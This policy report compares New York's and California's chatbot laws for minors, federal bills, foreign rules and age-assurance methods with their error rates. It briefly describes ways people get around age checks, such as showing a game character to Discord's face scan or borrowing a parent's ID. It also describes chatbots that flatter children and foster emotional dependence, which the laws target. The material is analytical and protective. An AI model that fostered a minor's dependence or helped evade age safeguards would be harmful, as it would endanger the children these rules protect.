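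- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help;
- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

The remaining category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that the governor's press release doesn't mention flattery, personal opinions or engagement, so an operator that relied on the release would miss three of the twelve categories.

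An operator may offer these features to adults, but only after checking their age, which means that an unverified user gets the minor's version.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with refunds, surrendered profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, which could be one reply, one child or one feature. If each child counts as one violation, offering a forbidden feature to 1,000 minors could cost an operator up to $25 million.

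The version of the bill introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), was much harsher. It would have let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a user harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The bill would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I." Lawmakers dropped these provisions but widened the rule on flattery, which had applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety.

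The signed text says the law starts on January 1, 2027, as do LaCasse, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026). Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June 1 and could not reconcile it with the text. Under the January version of the bill, the law would have started 180 days after signing, in late April, so anyone working from that version will also get the wrong date. Operators should plan for January 1, though the date could still change because New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, 2026).

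A list like this tells a company what to remove and lets a parent recognize a violation on the screen, but it typically fails by treating every item as equally avoidable. A model's replies vary, so an operator can make flattery rare but can't promise that it will never happen. The statute has no defense for an operator that took every sensible precaution. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum questions whether one unexpected reply would be enough for liability. Until a court decides, much depends on how much restraint the attorney general shows in enforcing the statute.

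### Reasonable measures in California

Adam's Law (SB 1119) is named after Adam Raine. It passed the state Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but operators can no longer avoid the rules for minors by not asking about age. They must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

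Where New York names bad features, California starts from harm. An operator must assess the risk of "covered harm" to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and then take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. The law recognizes four kinds of covered harm from a child's use of the chatbot:

1. physical or financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable;
2. psychological or emotional harm that was severe and reasonably foreseeable, judged by its effect on "a reasonable child";
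3. a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
4. illegal discrimination.

Under the second item, emotional harm counts only if it is severe by the standard of a reasonable child. But the children most at risk from a chatbot may be unusually lonely or already ill, and an operator could argue that a reply which devastated one depressed teenager would not have troubled a reasonable one. Physical harm carries no such test, so a girl who starves herself on a chatbot's advice has a stronger legal case than one who becomes miserable.

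If the operator admits minors, it must also publish a child safety policy, have a crisis protocol, and apply default settings that only a parent can change, including limits on time and memory. It must then take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output. The statute does not group them, but they fall into four categories. Four concern dangerous, medical or sexual content, such as encouraging self-harm or attempting a diagnosis. Five concern false intimacy: claiming to be conscious or human, simulating romance, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging emotional reliance, and excessive praise. Three would isolate the child from other people or undermine limits on use, such as discouraging the child from telling an adult about a danger. Two concern money: advertising in the chat and presenting purchases as necessary to continue the relationship. The chatbot may still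 give a child suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If 1,000 children are each affected by one violation, the maximum is $5 million if the violations are negligent and $15 million if they are intentional.

A child who suffers actual harm can sue too, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. This right covers failures in crisis response, usage reminders, default settings, notices that the chatbot is an AI, and the 14 outputs. It does not cover a skipped risk assessment or the sale of a child's data, and it covers breaches of the advertising rules only when the ad appears in the chat itself. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The child can recover actual damages and legal fees, but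 the new law has no equivalent of SB 243's $1,000 minimum. New York's law gives families no right to sue, which is a real loss because the conversations are private and a family may be the first outsider to read them.

Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin on July 1. The section that deletes SB 243's protections for known minors has no later start date, so as written, the break reminders and the duty to prevent sexual content seem to end in January, six months before anything replaces them. The crisis protocol that SB 243 requires for all users stays in force. The first independent audits are due by January 1, 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most companies that offer only companion chatbots.

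A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties overly prescriptive, and a startup group said small firms would bear disproportionate costs, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis written before the final amendments.

The bigger danger with "reasonable measures" is that a company can commission an evaluation and write a policy while its chatbot goes on telling teenagers that nobody else understands them. That chatbot would still break New York's rule, which is based on what the chatbot says. A standard could sensibly use both methods. Strict liability suits sexual role-play with a child and encouragement of suicide, because no amount of either is acceptable. Praise is a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how often a chatbot gets it wrong and what the operator did about it.

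### Giving parents control

The federal CHATBOT Act relies on parents. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that a Senate package would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards and create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access to and use of chatbots. Disclosure often accompanies this approach, on the theory that families can decide for themselves once they know what a product is.

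The EFF opposes the bill, and the title of Mullin's (2026) article gives its objection: *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Differences between families are a serious problem for this kind of rule. A parent of a 12-year-old may want to approve everything, while a parent of a 17-year-old may think a private conversation about sexuality is none of their business. Some teenagers turn to a chatbot because they are in danger at home, and a parent's dashboard could make things worse for them.

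Another practical problem is that many parents will never open the settings. If the controls are optional and off by default, their children get the ordinary product. Adam's Law handles this better because the strict settings stay on, and nobody can change them, when no parent has linked an account. The child loses some convenience but is still protected.

Disclosure is easy to provide and worth having, but it doesn't do much alone, because a teenager can know that a character isn't real and still be attached to it. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, its chats included a reminder that everything the characters said was made up.

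### A duty of care with testing before release

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that combines a duty of care with independent testing before release. A model bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it.

Neither part is enough alone. A duty of care can cover a harmful design that legislators didn't foresee, which a list can't. But a company may not learn what the duty required until a jury decides, years after the child was hurt. Independent tests clarify some of the duty in advance, because the operator has to show an outsider how its chatbot behaves before teenagers can use it. Adam's Law is weaker on this point because the operator does its own assessment before release, and the first independent audit can come long afterward.

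This form of rule can fail in two ways. A company may train its chatbot to pass a known test and do little about anything the test leaves out. "Release" is also hard to define, because an operator can alter a chatbot in minutes by rewriting its system prompt. If every edit requires a new test, companies will delay fixes, including safety fixes. But if only a new model requires one, an operator can turn a tested tutor into a simulated boyfriend without testing it again. California's approach is to require a new risk assessment after an update that "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs, and a model bill needs a similar threshold.

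### Which chatbots the definitions cover

A rule protects nobody if its definition leaves out the product that children use. The table compares three definitions on three ordinary products.

| | GUARD Act, as introduced | New York's S9051B | California's Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Homework assistant** | Must verify ages; closed to minors only if its design encourages emotional interaction | Covered, unless it serves only an exempt purpose and can't respond on anything else | Covered if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
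| **Game character** | Closed to minors if its design encourages simulated friendship or emotional interaction | Covered; no exemption for games | Exempt if it keeps to the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm |
| **Customer-service bot** | Exempt if it can't leave a narrow purpose | Exempt if it can't respond on other topics | Exempt if customer service is its only use |

New York's definition is the broadest. It covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses." ChatGPT easily meets that definition, although no court or regulator has applied it to ChatGPT yet. The Business Council of New York State called the definition overly broad and said the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, a trade group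 whose members include Google and Meta, gave a similar warning about tutoring and homework help, Brinsa reports.

The law does not ban chatbot tutors outright, since a chatbot can explain photosynthesis without any of the twelve features. But the worry about tutors has a basis in the text. A chatbot that introduces itself as "your tutor" arguably implies a professional relationship, because tutors are professionals. A history program that lets a student interview Abraham Lincoln presents itself as a real human being. The law exempts "research or technical assistance," which might cover a homework tool, but only if the tool cannot respond on other topics.

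The law doesn't cover a video game blacksmith with scripted lines, because he isn't generative AI. If a language model writes his lines, he counts as a fictional human character, and the studio can't offer him to a 16-year-old in New York, even if he talks only about swords.

The requirement that a customer-service bot be "unable" to discuss other topics is also hard to meet. In 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to write computer code. Telling a general model to stick to cars doesn't make it unable to do anything else, so a business that wants the exemption will need filters that block everything off topic.

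California's SB 243 applies to chatbots based on what they are capable of, and lawyers disagree about which ones it covers. Morrison Foerster wrote in 2025 that the law was aimed at simulated companionship, not ordinary task-based chatbots. Eichen and Leong think it probably also covers some general assistants, because a system need not be designed for companionship if it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when asked. Their reading is closer to the words of the statute, and it also protects teenagers who use a general assistant for company. A school tutor that keeps no record of past sessions would probably not be covered.

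The GUARD Act's ban depends on what a chatbot's design encourages. It does not cover a plain homework assistant, but it gives companies a reason to describe a friendly product as a productivity tool.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these bills. The House passed a package of online child safety measures on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless." The Senate package included the family accounts and the Kids Online Safety Act. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026)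 reports that the act went to the Senate floor on a unanimous vote. The two chambers still disagree about the duty of care.

Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control. At the end of October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

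If the GUARD Act has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced, like any other unpassed bill. An operator planning for 2027 should work from the state laws.

### Rules in other countries

Britain has no statute written specifically for chatbots. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that count as search services and services where users can share a chatbot's output with each other. A private conversation with a companion chatbot can fall outside both categories, in which case the Act applies only if the chatbot produces pornography. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover flattery or a chatbot character that acts possessively, since both are legal.

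The European Union's AI Act bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, if it materially distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This rule, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer than anything in British law to banning manipulative AI companions. But a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the significant harm, and the Act has no list of outputs to make that easier. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

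Australia regulates content. Under industry codes in force since March 2026, companion chatbots that can produce sexual material, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must use age assurance to keep it from children. Fines can reach A$49.5 million. A chatbot that shows a child none of this material but makes the child dependent on it could comply with a rule of this kind.

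China has gone further in regulating the relationship between user and chatbot. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required services to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and to provide a special mode for minors and controls over time and spending. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have to pass a security assessment. Like Adam's Law, the draft combined parental control, required safeguards and official review, but it gave the government a larger role than California gives its attorney general.

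### The companies' own rules

Companies had rules for teenagers before most of these laws existed. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who linked accounts with a teenager could set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice and image generation. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage teenagers to seek support from real people, and avoid engaging in romantic role-play or helping with extreme dieting. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

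OpenAI's principles and the two state laws have much the same rules on dangerous and sexual content, but they differ on defaults. OpenAI's controls left memory on until a parent turned it off, while Adam's Law requires it to be off until a parent turns it on, with some flexibility for operators when users are 16 or 17. These defaults have opposite results for the many families who never change the settings. New York's law restricts a chatbot's personality more than OpenAI's principles or Adam's Law do. For example, a chatbot that follows OpenAI's principles could tell a 15-year-old which of two novels it prefers, but New York's law forbids this because it is a personal opinion.

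A company can correct or weaken its own rules in an afternoon, faster than any legislature, and can do so without telling anyone. Parents knew nothing of Meta's internal guidelines until Reuters published them. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators that allow minors to use their chatbots to publish how they protect them and to keep that description accurate. If the description is false, a state can sue over the false promise, as several states already have in their cases against OpenAI.

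## Establishing which users are minors

Almost every rule for chatbots used by minors depends on the operator knowing which users are minors. Any method of identifying them will miss some minors, who then get the adult product, and flag some adults as minors, who then get the minors' product or none at all.

The harm from a mistaken age check depends on how the operator uses the result. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes checks that block minors from checks that give them safer defaults, and puts AI chatbots in the second group. A 16-year-old who gets a version of ChatGPT without sexual role-play can still do chemistry homework, so she has less reason to evade the check than a 16-year-old whom Character.AI has locked out. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses a few features under safer defaults but the whole product under a ban.

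The methods below are ordered roughly by how much a user has to hand over, from least to most. Cryptographic proof comes last because it usually starts with an identity document, although the operator learns very little.

### Self-declaration

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date or ticks a box. This needs no camera or document and excludes nobody, but minors can get the adult product by lying, and many do. Ofcom research published in 2022 found that about a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had registered as adults. In January 2025 Ofcom ruled that self-declaration does not count as highly effective age assurance (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*).

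Operators should still ask. A user who claims to be 15 gives up features by saying so, and is probably telling the truth.

### A signal from the device or app store

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shifts the job of asking for a user's age from the app to the device. According to Eichen and Leong, the operating system collects the age when someone sets up an account on the device. When the user downloads and launches a chatbot app, the app must request a signal giving one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats an operator that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range.

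The signal reveals only an age bracket, which makes it one of the more private methods. But the Act doesn't require anyone to check the age entered at setup, so the signal is only as accurate as that entry. It should work best for younger children, whose parents usually set up the phone and have no particular reason to lie. It should be less reliable when a 15-year-old sets up her own laptop, because she may have a reason to enter a false age.

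The signal also describes the account holder, who may not be the person typing. If a mother sets up the family tablet under her own name, every app on it will treat her 9-year-old as an adult. A chatbot that runs in a web browser may receive no signal. The system hasn't started, so no error rates exist yet, and a standard that relies on it should require them as soon as it starts.

### Prediction from behavior

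An operator can also guess a user's age from how they use the product. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this age inference and treats it separately from estimating age from a face.

OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction system in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model considers, which include how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user stated. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. When the system is unsure or has too little information, it applies the teenage protections. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 it has done this by placing the account in ChatGPT for Teens, the version also given to anyone who states an age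 from 13 to 17.

OpenAI's age predictions can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. OpenAI then sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the user can keep using the teen version until an appeal succeeds. Appeals go through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age prediction, but not the selfie or ID, and stops running age prediction on that account.

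The only public error rate comes from a leak. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Pew's survey suggests that roughly 12 million American teenagers use ChatGPT. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 1.4 million as adults. The real number should be lower, because teenagers who state their true age get the teen version regardless of how the system classifies them. OpenAI may also have improved the system since.

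It is harder to estimate how often the system mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been put in teen mode and resented having to give up privacy to get out. These complaints don't establish how common the mistake is. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no figures. Outsiders can't judge the system without the rates for both kinds of error, ideally broken down by age, since missing a 12-year-old is worse than missing someone who turns 18 next month.

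Inferring age from behavior also takes time. Rescorla and colleagues consider it a backup method because it can't establish anyone's age on first contact. A child who opens an account and claims to be 30 has no history to contradict her, so her protection depends on how consistently OpenAI treats missing information as a reason for caution.

### Facial age estimation

Facial estimation guesses a person's age without trying to identify them. Software finds the face in a camera image and checks that it belongs to a live person. A model trained on photographs of people of known age then estimates the person's age, and the operator compares the estimate with a threshold. The method does not require the operator to keep the image.

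NIST, the US standards agency, runs the main public test of age-estimation algorithms, trying developers' algorithms on its own collection of about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST reports the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age in either direction. On the same set of photographs, the best algorithm's error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

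Results for teenagers have improved too. In May 2024, the algorithms' average error for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. That October, an algorithm from the British company Yoti reduced the average error to 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

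Facial age estimation may be more accurate on phones than these figures suggest. *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post by Rescorla on Educated Guesswork, notes that NIST's images are small and uneven in quality. It gives an average error of 2.67 years for 13- to 17-year-olds on those images, compared with 1.1 years in Yoti's own tests on larger ones. Yoti has an interest in reporting a low error, but Rescorla notes that independent testing in Australia came closer to Yoti's result than to NIST's.

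That testing was part of a trial the Australian government commissioned before it set a minimum age for social media. The final report, in September 2025, concluded that age assurance was feasible and that no single method suited every service. Australia's public broadcaster had reported in June 2025 that, in preliminary results, face scans placed students within 18 months of their real age 85% of the time. An estimate within that margin could still put a 15-year-old over a limit of 16, and the other 15% of estimates were further off. Ofcom has also said that few tools can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

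Operators allow for errors in age estimates by adding a buffer. If the legal limit is 18, they might admit only people who look at least 25 and send everyone else to a stronger check. In NIST's May 2025 update, the best algorithm under this policy let through 1.7% of people it should have stopped, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Many young adults face the stronger check, since most 19-year-olds don't look 25. Rijo reports that, for one vendor, raising the threshold from 25 to 31 cut the share wrongly let through from 2.9% to 0.3% but increased the share of adults wrongly stopped from 8.2% to 19.9%.

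Averages also hide large differences between groups. In NIST's first report, every algorithm was less accurate on women than on men. One algorithm classified 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe as 25 or older, and 84% of those born in West Africa. Such gaps could deny a West African 17-year-old the protection he is entitled to, as well as unfairly turn away adults, which is the more commonly discussed problem. A standard should therefore set error limits both overall and for each group.

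No age estimation algorithm is best for every use. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the ages that matter, the demographics, the image resolution and the threshold. A vendor's top ranking for stopping underage drinkers is therefore weak evidence of how well its algorithm handles 13-year-olds.

Age estimates can also vary between photos of the same person. When NIST ran its first group of algorithms on daily self-portraits that one person took over a decade, the estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation above two years, even for the steadiest algorithm. A minor who fails an age check might pass on another day, so an operator that allows unlimited retries will have a higher real error rate than its vendor advertises.

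Some users also cheat deliberately. In July 2025, people in Britain passed a face check on Discord, a chat service, by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Someone using a desktop computer can also bypass the camera and feed in fake video, which is harder to do on a locked-down phone.

### Identity documents

The user photographs a driver's license or passport and then takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date and checks that the document looks genuine and that the selfie matches its photo. This is the most accurate of the common methods for people who have a valid document of their own.

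About 9% of American adults lack a valid driver's license, according to Educated Guesswork, which counts them as failures of document checks because the checks would reject eligible people. The post estimates that on a site with an audience like Facebook's, document checks would reject 11.3% of adults and facial age estimation would reject 6.9%. Facial estimation rejects fewer because it mostly fails people in their late teens and early twenties, and most adult users are over 25, whereas document checks fail people of every age. These estimates are rough, since some people without a license have a passport, but they are a good argument against treating documents as the gold standard.

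Minors are even less likely than adults to have ID. This matters a great deal when a law sets a minimum age of 16, because 16-year-olds then have to prove their age. It matters much less when a chatbot gives all unverified users the version for minors, since only adults then need to prove their age.

An adult can also lend a child a document, bank card or phone. Rescorla and colleagues report that children in China often borrow their parents' IDs to get around the limits on gaming.

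### Cryptographic proof of age

With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show that they are at least 18 without disclosing their name or birth date. An authority, such as the agency that issues driver's licenses, checks the birth date once and puts a digitally signed credential on the person's phone. When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the phone uses the credential to calculate a short piece of data. The chatbot's operator can use this data to confirm that a trusted authority signed a credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago, but learns nothing else from it. A well-designed system produces proofs that nobody can link to one another, even if the operator and the authority compare records.

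A simpler technique called selective disclosure sends only the "over 18" line of a signed credential. It reveals equally little at the time, but an authority that cooperates with the operator can trace the credential to its holder.

The age on a credential is as accurate as the document it is based on, but someone with no document usually can't get a credential. A teenager with a parent's unlocked phone may be able to use the parent's credential. Rescorla and colleagues rate zero-knowledge proofs among the most private options and note that few services had deployed them by January 2026.

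### What moving the threshold does

Facial estimation and behavioral prediction both produce a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before it treats an account as a minor's. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and its classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users who are minors and 900,000 who are adults, and a classifier flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It catches 90,000 minors, misses 10,000, and flags 45,000 adults. A third of the 135,000 flagged accounts therefore belong to adults, largely because adults outnumber minors nine to one. People who hear "5% error" may mistakenly expect one flagged account in twenty to be wrong.

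The table shows what the same hypothetical classifier might do at a looser and a stricter setting.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser** | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| **Middle** | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| **Stricter** | 98% | 20% | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

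Moving from the looser setting to the middle one protects 15,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each minor. The next step protects 8,000 more minors and flags 135,000 more adults, or about 17 for each minor. Whether 17 is too many depends on what a flag does. If it removes erotic role-play until the adult takes a selfie, 17 may be acceptable. If it closes the account, the operator will face pressure to loosen the setting, which would leave more minors unprotected. This is a practical reason to offer a decent version for minors rather than exclude them, since the operator can then be stricter about age.

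The results also depend on who uses the product. On an office assistant where 2% of accounts belong to minors, the middle setting flags 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong. On a character app where half the users are minors, about 5% of the flags are wrong. An operator that reports only "90% accuracy" leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know: how many minors it misses, how many adults it flags, and roughly how many of its users are minors.

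### What the state laws require

Adam's Law gives a California operator two options, one of which is to determine each user's age, relying on the device signal where there is one. Where the signal can't establish age, as in many browsers, the operator must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor." Regulations due by the end of 2026 will define that standard. Eichen and Leong write that the draft permits facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proof but rejects self-declaration. Their summary doesn't mention behavioral prediction, so OpenAI shouldn't assume its system will be enough for people who use ChatGPT in a browser.

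The alternative is to protect every user as a minor. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the operator must then keep the default settings, including a two-hour daily limit and no persistent memory, unless it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child. Adults who want more than two hours a day therefore still have to prove their age. This option suits a homework tutor better than a general assistant that people use all day at work.

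Unlike the protections it triggers, the age section has no delayed start date, so operators should plan to choose between the options by January 1, 2027.

The parental controls have a weak point. Only a parent can change a minor's default settings, but the provisions on those settings don't say how an operator should establish that someone is a parent. Rescorla and colleagues explain that this is hard because a service may be able to verify that someone claiming to be a child's parent is an adult without verifying the relationship. A 15-year-old with a second email address could have a 19-year-old friend pose as a parent within minutes.

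Under New York's S9051B, an operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer several methods of checking age, at least one of which doesn't use government ID, and delete the age data after the check, LaCasse reports.

If the operator deletes the user's birth date and keeps only the answer "minor," it can't know when the user turns 18. It can wait for the user to ask for a new check, which is somewhat inconvenient for an 18-year-old but avoids a database of children's birth dates.

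Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service and has no equivalent of California's second option. Eichen and Leong say draft regulations from August suggest that largely the same techniques will satisfy both states.

None of the three chatbot laws sets a numerical limit on errors. The best model available is the set of limits New York's attorney general has proposed under a different law, on social media feeds. A method could misclassify as adults no more than 0.1% of children up to age 7, 1% of those aged 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. The limits are strictest for the children who are easiest to recognize and whom errors could harm most. With each age weighted equally, the limits for ages 13 to 17 average 5.6%, less than half the 12% miss rate reported for OpenAI's system.

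The same proposal would require a method to detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat, a much less useful number. Rescorla objects that it depends on which attempts are counted, since a system can easily catch 98% of clumsy fakes and still miss the one good trick that spreads around a school. There may be nothing to detect if an older friend takes the test for a minor.

### What Australia has measured

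Australia has enforced a national age limit of this kind for longer than any other country. Since December 10, 2025, it has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The rule does not cover chatbots, but enforcing an age limit on them poses a similar problem.

In January 2026 Australia's eSafety Commissioner said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the roughly 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15. Some children had accounts on several platforms, some accounts were probably dormant, and some presumably belonged to people over 16. The figure shows that Meta and its rivals, which had years to look for young users voluntarily, could find a large number of them once they had a legal reason to look.

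The figure still only counts accounts closed in the first weeks. It would include the account of a 14-year-old who opened another the same evening with her mother's help. In research for the government's publicity campaign, which Rescorla and colleagues cite, 34% of parents and carers said they were willing to help a child evade the limit. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they did, but a third of parents is a large share. Judging the policy would require surveying the same children before and after it took effect about which services they use, and checking whether their sleep, mood and contact with friends changed.

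### Privacy, anonymity and exclusion

Human Rights Research Center's *Age Assurance and the Erosion of Online Anonymity in the United States* (2026) defends the old age checkbox because, although it didn't work, it let people read and write online without disclosing who they were. Losing that anonymity could be worse on chatbots than on most services, because people ask chatbots about abuse, debts, sexuality and symptoms they haven't shown a doctor, and some won't ask if a passport photo is attached to the account.

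The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Age Verification for Online Platforms* (2026) counters that age verification is technically achievable and already in use. This answers the objection that it can't be done, but not the one about anonymity. A better reply is that the operator only needs to know whether the user is an adult, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish that without revealing anything else. But most people don't yet have the credential such a proof requires. More commonly, a separate company sees the user's face or document and learns which service they want to enter, and the user has to trust that company not to keep or share the information.

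Discord showed the risk of that trust in October 2025, when it disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's systems and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had submitted the IDs mostly to appeal decisions about their age, so each adult wrongly flagged as a minor adds to the documents that can be stolen. This is another drawback of the strict setting in the table above, and a reason to require whoever checks a document to delete it immediately. Persona's seven-day limit on keeping documents for ChatGPT is short for the industry but longer than a yes-or-no answer requires.

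Predicting age from behavior doesn't require an identity document, but it raises a different objection because it analyzes people's conversations to infer something they may not have chosen to reveal. An operator can fairly answer that its model already processes those conversations to reply. But an adult who wants OpenAI to stop predicting their age has to verify it through Persona, which is also intrusive.

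Adults resist these checks. Foundation for American Innovation's *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance* (2026) reports that a petition against Britain's new age checks gathered 500,000 signatures within days in July 2025, while downloads of some virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,000%. When Louisiana began requiring checks for pornography, one large company reported an 80% fall in traffic from the state. Minors can't account for all of that. But pornography is a poor guide to what would happen with chatbots, because its users often have no account and don't want one, whereas regular ChatGPT users have usually already given OpenAI an email address.

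The design of the minor's version can answer much of the privacy objection to age checks. If unverified adults can still get frank, accurate replies about contraception or an abusive partner, the check restricts only erotic role-play and persistent memory, which few people urgently need. If the minor's version refuses anything sensitive, adults must verify their age to get help, and the objection becomes very strong. Teenagers who need the same help would also be worse off, since they can't pass the check.

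Some adults will fail whichever single check an operator picks. They may have no ID, cover their faces for religious reasons, or have a facial difference that the software handles poorly. Offering more than one method considerably reduces the number who fail, but Educated Guesswork estimates that about 20% of American 18-year-olds would fail both facial estimation and a document check. Rescorla and colleagues would let people choose their method instead of forcing them through a fixed sequence, so that anyone with access to a more private one can use it. Each added method also gives minors another way to pass, since they only have to beat the weakest one. New York's requirement for several methods will therefore help both an adult without a passport and a 15-year-old whose older brother is willing to sit in front of the camera.

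## Limiting features that prolong use or build attachment

Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to decide what the chatbot may do to keep that user talking. California and New York have both written rules on this, which two hypothetical users can help test. One is a 16-year-old boy who spends three hours on a Sunday writing a history essay with a chatbot's help. The other is a lonely 13-year-old girl who talks to a companion character for fifty minutes every night. Most adults would worry more about the girl, even though the boy uses the chatbot far longer that day.

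### What a company gains from longer use

A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer someone scrolls, because each extra post costs almost nothing to show and every few posts can be an ad. Chatbots are more expensive to run because every reply requires running the language model, and replies tend to cost more as a conversation grows and the model has more text to process. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats for six hours a day may cost the company more than she pays.

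A chatbot company's incentive to prolong use or build attachment depends on how it makes money. If it sells ads or charges by the message, it profits from extra use as long as that use brings in more than the replies cost. If it sells subscriptions, it mainly needs people not to cancel, so its ideal customer is very attached to the product but uses it moderately. A limit on hours weakens the incentive to prolong use but does little about the incentive to build attachment.

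Many companies combine these sources of income. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular companion apps and found that five sold premium add-ons and three showed ads. According to the paper, sessions can last as long as in games, but many users eventually leave. Teenagers who pay nothing can still be valuable to a company because they raise the growth figures it shows investors, their conversations may help train its next model, and some will pay later.

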